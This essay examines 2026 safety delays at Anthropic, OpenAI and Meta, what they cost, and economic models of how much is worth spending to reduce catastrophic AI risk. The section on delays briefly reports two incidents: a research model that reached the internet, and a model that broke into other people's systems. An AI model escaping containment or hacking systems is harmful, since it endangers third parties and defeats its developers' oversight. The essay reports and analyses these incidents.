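Anthropic's longest delay was to the release of Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company held the model back for four months. *Same Song, New Ticker* (techtrenches.dev) dates the delay from February to June and quotes him as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Four months may overstate the delay, because Anthropic was still training the early version in February and would have needed some time to prepare a release anyway.

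The second long delay was in pretraining. Anthropic disclosed in its 26 October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The company had put off the start of training, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would begin in January instead of November. This is probably the same delay, since the stage, the approximate length and one of the reasons match.

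Amodei gave better alignment as a second reason for waiting, and he attributed the decision to a higher safety standard, not to an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after moving dozens earlier. These moves are separate from the transfer of 150 product engineers in April. The dozens moved earlier came mainly from the teams that train and run models, and the new group includes senior technical leaders. Such people are harder to replace than chips, so Anthropic may be giving up more by moving them than by delaying the model.

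Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The pause cannot have covered every new model, because Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. According to techtrenches.dev, the pause applies to some newer models until Anthropic improves the filters that block misuse.

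After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. Three such models a year would mean six weeks of waiting. Anthropic would lose much less than six weeks of research, since staff could keep using the previous model and the rule exempts safety work.

Meta has disclosed much less. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Without an original release date or an account of what Meta's staff did during the delay, outsiders cannot tell what it cost or whether it moved any resources into safety.

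### What the delays cost

None of the three companies has published how much its delays cost. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Reports of OpenAI's revenue come from unnamed sources, so days and chips are better measures of its losses.

Anthropic's published revenue allows a rough upper estimate for the pretraining delay. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, and the increase was $5.2 billion. Suppose that revenue keeps growing by this amount each quarter, that all the growth depends on new models, and that starting pretraining six weeks late makes all of it arrive six weeks late. With 13 weeks in a quarter, the loss would be

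$5.2 billion × 6/13 ≈ $2.4 billion per quarter

for as long as Anthropic stayed six weeks behind its original schedule. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because some growth comes from new customers for existing models, and later work may make up some of the time. It would be larger if a rival released a better model first and kept the customers it won. Any loss would also come later, since a model that has not begun pretraining is still far from sale.

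The same method works poorly for Mythos. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, while the company withheld Mythos for most of that time. Because compute was scarce, serving Mythos would have taken chips away from other models. Anthropic therefore lost only the extra revenue Mythos would have earned on the same chips, plus any customers who left for a rival. Amodei's description of a lost lead may be a better guide than lost sales to what Anthropic gave up.

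| What stopped | How long | Trigger | Revenue or lead plausibly lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, July to August | Hugging Face incident | No sum published; up to two weeks' progress on these models |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, at most 39 days | Hugging Face incident and rapid gains in capability | No sum published; at most 39 days on this run |
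| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | From 7 August; ready for release by 1 September | Signs of critical hacking ability | No sum published; no earlier release date to compare |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | No sum published; up to 11 days' progress |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended from 28 September | Researchers' safety concerns | No sum published; extra sales over the original Astra |
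| Anthropic: release of Mythos | Four months, February to June | Anthropic's own view of the risk | No sum published; a large part of a lead of several months |
| Anthropic: work of 150 product engineers and most new features | Early April to early summer | Security falling behind the models | No sum published; 25 to 38 years of engineering work |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Incidents disclosed in July | No sum published; most training resumed |
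| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | A higher safety standard; no incident | No sum published; six weeks of lead, and at most about $2.4 billion a quarter on the assumptions above |
| Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Under way on 30 November | Filters against misuse not ready | No sum published; Amodei calls the delays costly |
| Meta: a Muse model | Not disclosed | Safety and security concerns | No sum published; no basis for an estimate |

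Anthropic's share price does not show whether investors expected the delay to cost the company money. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, according to techtrenches.dev. A loss of $2.4 billion would also have been only about 0.2 percent of the value of a company worth around $1.3 trillion, too little to detect in such a large move.

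### Sacrifices or repairs

All of these delays except Meta's pass the first of the four tests, because each company gave up something identifiable, such as training time, product features or a release date. Meta disclosed too little to tell whether its delay passes.

The second test, whether the company would have acted anyway, is harder to pass. A software company with no concern about catastrophe would also stop a product that had broken into other people's systems, if only to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. Regulators also apply pressure. In October the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about the safety and security of its products, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI's two-week halt, its September pause and Anthropic's suspension of risky environments all followed incidents, and the companies resumed most of the work after making repairs. These pauses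 look mainly like security work that any competent firm would do.

Some of the delays went beyond what repairs required. After restarting other training, OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it waited for more evidence that its models were aligned. It also slowed Astra before that model had caused any known harm. Anthropic likewise began its April effort without a public incident forcing it to act, although protecting weights from theft also benefits its shareholders. It had the same mixed motives for the six-week pretraining delay. The time spent on alignment is more likely to be a sacrifice than the time spent on preventing theft, but Anthropic has not separated the two.

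The decisions to withhold Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra are the strongest candidates for costly trade-offs. Each company had a model that customers would probably have paid for, and reportedly held it back because of what it might do. But each also had a commercial motive to wait, because a disaster soon after release would have hurt the company.

The results vary widely on the third test, size. OpenAI's August restrictions lowered total chip use in the workloads it analysed by about 2 percent, while six weeks is more than a tenth of a year's progress on Anthropic's main model. Neither company has published how many product engineers it employs, so the 150 cannot be expressed as a share.

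Outsiders also have to trust the companies' dates. Techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and that the company alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to start. The essay concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which makes it likely that Anthropic did move something. Amodei claims the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but writes that at other times it does not, or has no real choice.

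There is some evidence on the fourth test, which is whether companies stay cautious when they stand to lose more by it. OpenAI paused again, more broadly, about three weeks after restarting its largest run. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone in February, but it announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to satisfy. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January. An extension would be more convincing evidence than the first six weeks of the delay, especially if a rival had released a stronger model by then.

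## How much a reduction in catastrophic risk is worth

On generous assumptions, a six-week delay in training costs Anthropic at most $2.4 billion a quarter. Whether that is a high price depends on how much danger the delay removes and how much people would pay to remove it. Governments already put a price on small dangers when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. In the last two decades, economists and philosophers have applied the same method to disasters that could kill most of humanity.

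The method rests on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much money people would trade for small reductions in their risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. American agencies use a figure of about $10 million, based mainly on studies of how much extra employers pay for dangerous jobs. European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk.

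At this rate, removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 330 million Americans die is worth $330 billion. A loss of $2.4 billion would be worthwhile for the country if it removed a 1 in 1.4 million chance of that outcome. But Anthropic would bear the loss, and almost all of the benefit would go to other people, so the value to society is a poor guide to what a company will pay.

### Jones's calculation

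*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade or two. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP.

That figure assumes the spending removes the whole risk. To drop the assumption, Jones, an economist at Stanford, builds a model in which a typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The person chooses x to maximise

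u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life after the dangerous period, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period, which falls as spending rises. The model takes the arrival of AI as given, so it leaves out what people would lose if safety measures slowed growth. The main version gives no weight to future generations.

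Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly the money works. Jones's baseline has a risk of 1 percent, half of it removable, and a dangerous period of ten years. He chooses α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. One year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and a second year's GDP cuts it only to 0.625 percent.

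The best level of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is the expected future life gained by spending that dollar on safety. If the loss exceeds the gain even for the first dollar, the best amount to spend on safety is zero.

Jones reports these results for the baseline and for changes to one assumption at a time:

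| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only 20 percent of the risk removable | 5.9 |
| 80 percent of the risk removable | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
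| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is lower than in the baseline, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from anywhere between 0 and 2 percent and varying most other assumptions as widely. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. In 33.1 percent of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. The average rose to 18.4 percent when the simulations also counted one future generation, and to 20.7 percent when the risk could be as high as 10 percent.

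Jones's stated conclusions are more modest than these averages. In a January 2025 draft, he called it "optimal" to spend at least 1 percent of GDP in most scenarios, but in the published chapter he claims only that such spending "can be justified". In slides from August 2025, he described a third of 1 percent, or about $100 billion a year, as straightforward to justify. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not give the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

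### A problem with the time units

The percentages in the table look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He values removing all of the removable risk in the baseline at 0.6 of a year's GDP. The person in the model spends 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP, which is more than twice that value, and removes only two thirds of the risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version, from which the table comes. The model's estimate of how far the risk falls is based on ten years of safety spending, but its estimate of the cost compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with the loss of only one year's consumption.

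Counting the cost in all ten years changes the condition for spending anything at all. With ξ as the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, and the rest of a life worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting, the first dollar is worth spending only if

−ln(1 − ξ) × φδ₀ × 120 > 1

In the baseline, the left side is 0.69 × 0.005 × 120, or about 0.42. The first dollar spent buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. With the same correction, the best amount is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is about 5 percent of GDP. Many more of the simulations would also give zero.

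The correction does not refute Jones's argument, because his baseline assumes that spending reduces risk very little. Under that baseline, the United States would have to spend about $31 trillion to lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If the risk is 5 percent, the median answer to some questions in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8 percent of GDP. His simpler estimate of 5 percent a year counts the full cost and avoids the mismatch, but only because it assumes that the spending removes the risk entirely.

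If a life is valued at $10 million, spending 1 percent of American GDP once, about $310 billion, breaks even for Americans if it removes about one chance in 10,000 that everyone dies. In Jones's baseline, the first $310 billion removes only a third as much risk. Nobody has the evidence to say whether he is too pessimistic about the effect of the spending, but the threshold is low enough that a person could think extinction unlikely and still favour the spending.

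### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones got the idea for his calculation from the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate he gives as around 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people and governments restricted economic activity. He argues that if many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

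The figures suggest that $10 million a life is not wildly out of line with what people will give up. Four percent of GDP is about $3,400 a person at today's incomes, while avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death would be worth $30,000 at the usual $10 million a life. But the 0.3 percent counts people who died despite the precautions. To judge whether the country got good value, we would need to know how many deaths the precautions prevented.

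Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have given up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

The pandemic also differs from AI risk in that much of the lost output came from individuals who limited their own activity. Someone who stopped eating in restaurants lowered his own chance of infection that week, and he could read the number of deaths in the newspaper. A taxpayer who funds research on AI safety gets the same protection as a neighbour who pays nothing, and may never learn whether the research worked. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that a society will accept a large economic loss to reduce a danger it can see, but much weaker evidence that voters would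 accept the same loss for a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

A much smaller programme can pass the test with more modest assumptions. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether the American government's standard method of judging safety rules would support spending more to reduce the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

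The risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. Since a catastrophe of this kind would kill at least five people in nine, each American has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

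They then describe a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that it lowers the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. The benefit is

0.00055 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 expected lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The assumptions are unfavorable to the package. Seven million dollars is the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, whose main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. The 7 percent discount rate is the highest that federal guidance requires, and the calculation counts all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end. It also leaves out everyone outside the United States. Even so, the benefit is more than one and a half times the cost, and Americans alive today would receive about $517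 billion of it. The package would cost them around $120 per person each year.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, the higher value of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the costs.

Nearly $300 billion of the package's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs would pay for pandemic defences such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion over the decade. The calculation for the whole package therefore gives little direct support for large spending on AI safety and governance. However, on the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on them is worthwhile if it removes even a 1-in-65,000 chance of a global catastrophe.

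Governments were spending far less than this. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, while the pandemic measures in the package would cost about $30 billion a year. The paper also estimates that worldwide spending on catastrophic risks from AI was under $100 million a year. That figure now looks out of date. Anthropic's safety compute alone probably cost several times as much in the first half of 2026, although some of it went to everyday problems rather than catastrophic risks.

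### How much concern for the distant future adds

Longtermists give great weight to making the long-run future go well. Some argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think this argument is unsuitable for guiding a democratic government because it would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. For example, it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would remove a government that did this from office.

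They also expect this extra sacrifice to achieve little, because the best measures would already have been funded on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. Later measures have less danger left to reduce. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading widely this decade and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation, for a combined risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, cutting the total to 0.5 percent. An early-warning network would halve the second. Alone, it would also cut the total by 0.5 percentage points, but if the laboratories are already safer, it would cut the total by only 0.25 points.

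The argument is persuasive for measures that overlap in this way, but it depends on the cheap measures being the effective ones. If the most dangerous problem were expensive to address, a government that valued only present lives would spend too little by longtermist standards. Jones's results support this, since counting a single future generation nearly doubles the level of spending he finds best.

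Shulman and Thornley give longtermists the secondary role of persuading other citizens to pay for projects that protect the future. Some of these projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could start again, would save few people alive today but might prevent extinction. If Americans became willing to contribute $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such projects. It would then base the amount on what citizens want to pay for the future rather than on a theory of what they owe it.

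### Why the sums do not add up

If a country applied Jones's method separately to AI, pandemics and nuclear war and found that each justified spending a tenth of its income, it would be a mistake to add these shares together. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when prevention projects are large, the value of preventing one disaster depends on which others society prevents.

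In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. Preventing a disaster means giving up a fixed fraction of consumption both now and later. Welfare at each date is −1/c, where c is consumption, so it falls faster as people become poorer. Preventing only one disaster is worth 40 percent of consumption. Preventing both is worth 60 percent rather than 80, because people who have already given up 40 percent feel any further loss more sharply.

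Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35 percent. Each project looks worthwhile, since 35 is less than 40. With consumption now set at 1, the outcomes are:

| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing only one of the two disasters, even though preventing each passes a cost-benefit test when judged alone. Preventing both is still better than preventing neither.

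A second potential disaster also raises the value of preventing the first. People would pay 33 percent to prevent a disaster if it were the only one, but 40 percent if another were looming, because they expect to be poorer and each unit of consumption they save will matter more. A study of AI risk alone can therefore undervalue AI safety by ignoring the other dangers, and overstate the best AI budget by ignoring the money needed to address them.

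Ranking the disasters and dealing with the worst first does not always produce the best plan. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three disasters in which preventing the first offers by far the best return. If society could prevent only one, it should choose that one, but if it could prevent any number of them, it should prevent only the other two.

This matters little for small programmes. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.13 percent of GDP, which hardly changes how much people value their remaining income. At 15.8 percent of GDP, the interaction is too large to ignore.

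### Invented probabilities and unknown effects

Nobody has observed a global catastrophe as Shulman and Thornley define it, so every probability in these calculations is a judgment, and the judgments vary widely. One estimate they cite for the annual chance of an American-Russian nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis runs from 0.02 to 0.5 percent, a 25-fold range. They concede that the AI figures are the most speculative, and that machine learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers to slightly different wordings of the same questions.

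The paper replies that the probabilities need only exceed some low value. This works well for the total risk: if it were 1 percent a decade instead of 1.85, the package would still be worth its cost as long as it removed 0.1 points. The reply is weaker for the 0.1-point reduction, which matters more. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the margin is thin under the cautious assumptions. The paper defends the 0.1-point figure by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim clearer but provides no evidence for it.

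The two calculations also differ in how much they expect spending to reduce risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect from the same sum. The estimates cover different dangers, and spending on vaccines may well reduce risk more per dollar than spending on AI research. But neither figure comes from measurement, and a twentyfold difference is enough to change whether the spending is worthwhile.

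The value of reducing risk can be estimated more reliably for pandemics, because the estimate doesn't depend on the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Economists have estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual probability of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. AI has no comparable history of catastrophes on which to base such a calculation.

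Jones deals with uncertainty by varying his assumptions, which helps show which of them matter. But 8.1 percent, the average of the best budgets across his 10 million simulations, may not be the budget with the best expected result. Each simulation finds the best budget for someone who knows the size of the risk and how well spending works, while a real government knows neither and has to choose one budget for all the possibilities.

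### When everyone might die

The $10 million figure comes from people accepting slightly more danger for slightly more pay, so it may not hold for large risks. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, call it a "local" measure for this reason. They expect people to value avoiding a high probability of death at much more than the standard rate. But almost nobody could pay $10 million, even to escape certain death, because it is about seven times what an average American consumes in a lifetime. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth more than a century of the country's GDP.

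This objection has more force against Jones than against Shulman and Thornley. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger than the 1 in 10,000 risks typical of the studies behind the $10 million figure, and few households could pay $100,000 a person to remove it. Jones's model partly allows for this by assuming that each further dollar of consumption is more painful to give up. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers an American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 a year, well inside the range of those studies. When they instead valued each year of healthy life at $100,000, they got a benefit of $412 billion, which only just covers the package's cost.

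Extinction also differs from a large number of separate deaths because it would kill people's children along with them. A roofer who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects his children to outlive him, and his wage doesn't show what he would pay to protect them and everyone else at once. Shulman and Thornley suggest placing a higher value on preventing deaths in a catastrophe than on preventing road deaths because dying in a catastrophe would be more unpleasant, much as American and British officials have recommended for cancer deaths.

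Pindyck and Martin's figures show that, with a common estimate of the value of life and a strong aversion to losses, the standard value makes a disaster that kills 80 percent of the population exactly as bad as one that kills nobody but cuts everyone's consumption by 62 percent. Most people would surely choose poverty over a four-in-five chance of death. So for the largest catastrophes, the standard value probably understates what people stand to lose, even if they could not afford to pay more to prevent that loss.

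## What is lost when a beneficial technology arrives later

Jones's model of safety spending leaves out what people lose, which can include their lives, if caution delays a useful technology. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease, and a technology that cured most diseases would save tens of millions of lives for each year earlier it arrived. Anyone who wants to delay such a technology for safety has to weigh those deaths against the catastrophe the delay might prevent.

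### Astronomical waste

In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by waiting to settle other stars, while starlight that could support people goes unused. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at about 10¹³. If each star could support ten billion people, a century's delay would prevent 10²³ lives, or tens of trillions every second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be closer to 10³⁸ lives a century.

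Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, and who counts people not yet born, should care more about preventing extinction than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause last for years or decades, so a delay loses far less of the future than extinction would. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 10 million years, and this utilitarian should accept a delay of that length in exchange.

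Bostrom grants in the essay that speed matters more to someone who cares only about people alive today, since most of them will die before the benefits arrive. He returned to this case more than twenty years later.

### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far more capable than people to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people alive today and asks which launch date would give them the longest life expectancy.

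In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would end ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability p, a launch raises average life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

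The 97 percent figure would be a strange basis for a decision, because by this measure a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is as good as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the other 3 percent living for 1,400 years. The model also allows only two choices, launching now or never launching, while Bostrom's main question is how long to wait if safety research is making a launch less dangerous.

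For this he assumes that people face a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Roughly, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than a person's chance of dying that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded.

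*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the best delays when safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3 percent a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
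| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year of life is worth less than the last | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but they can be much longer when safety research is slow and people discount the future. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the best delay under the assumptions in the second row is 29 years for an initial risk of 50 percent and 76 years for an initial risk of 80 percent.

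### A year's deaths against a year's safety

A simpler calculation shows how much safety a year of delay has to buy. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. The calculation assumes that:

- the technology is ready now and would prevent 90 percent of ordinary deaths as soon as people launched it;
- a catastrophe would either happen at launch and kill everyone or not happen at all;
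- only people now alive count, and every death counts equally, whatever the person's age;
- waiting a year changes the risk of catastrophe and nothing else.

A year's delay then costs about 56 million lives. To break even, it must lower the probability of catastrophe by

56 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The exact figure is slightly lower, about 0.6 percentage points at a 10 percent risk, because launching sooner saves those 56 million people only if the launch succeeds. A year's delay would be worth those deaths if it cut the risk from 11 percent to 10, but not if it cut the risk only from 10.5 percent to 10.

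If people born over the next thousand years also count, and the other assumptions stay the same, today's rate of about 130 million births a year raises the loss from a catastrophe from 8.2 billion lives to 138 billion. The break-even reduction falls to 0.04 percentage points. Over the billion years that *Astronomical Waste* considers, the break-even reduction is practically zero.

In Gan's example, a twelve-month pause lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 40, far more than any of these thresholds require, but he assumed that reduction. Anthropic's six-week delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile if it held back such a technology for the full six weeks. It probably won't hold the technology back that long, because other companies are still working on their own models.

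The timing model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* overstates the loss from waiting. Its annual death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right life expectancy, but would mean 205 million deaths worldwide in the first year, more than three times the real number. This is because the model doesn't account for age, and most people who die in a given year are old. With the world's actual death rate of about 0.76 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of 11 years for an initial risk of 20 percent, instead of eight months. That is too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but the delays in the table are probably too short, especially those of a few months.

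### Fast development and a late pause

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it directly, before anyone puts it into wide use. In his example, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that.

Suppose the system is five years away and research removes 10 percent of the risk a year until then. If today's risk is 20 percent, the best pause after the system is built lasts 3.6 months. At 50 percent it lasts 1.3 years, and at 80 percent it lasts three years. If people could also speed up the first five years, the model's best strategy at 20 percent, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build the system immediately, study it for 1.3 years and then launch it.

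The lengths of these pauses deserve little weight because they mostly reflect the schedule Bostrom assumed, in which the burst of progress lasts 3.6 months and the next phase ends at 1.3 years. The argument for pausing late is more persuasive than the numbers, since researchers can learn things from a finished system that they cannot learn from its weaker predecessors.

Bostrom also models safety tests, whose results can shorten or lengthen the wait. In the same five-year scenario, with no prior knowledge of how dangerous the system is, testing raises the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 percent to 11.5 percent. Bostrom assumes that the people in charge will hold back a system that fails.

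Delay also affects people differently. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live through a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as it should under many theories of justice, the best launch date is earlier.

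At 58, Häggström might seem to have an interest in speed, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper's advice to reach the dangerous system quickly is accelerationist, but its advice to pause there is not. Bostrom himself says his analysis does not support any particular policy, partly because it leaves out future generations.

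### How much risk is prosperity worth?

A delay would postpone other benefits besides longer life. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Jones's 2023 working paper starts with an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Both numbers are made up for illustration. An American's year of life is worth around $250,000, about six times a year's consumption. In his model, society should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10, because beyond that point lives are too valuable to risk for more growth.

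Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Under this assumption, consumption must grow 55-fold before the value of life rises from 6 to 10 years' worth of consumption. That growth takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is about 33 percent.

Under the alternative function, satisfaction cannot rise above a certain level, however much people consume. The parameter γ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility, and higher values mean a faster fall. With γ = 2, the multiple reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 percent, so society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk. If the AI carries a 2 percent risk each year, society should not use it at all under either function, because the ratio of growth to risk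 is only 5.

In Jones's second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking in three cases.

| Value of γ | 10% growth, same death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
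| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people soon reach the limit of what consumption can add to their lives. Halving the death rate justifies a larger risk, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both concern whether people are alive.

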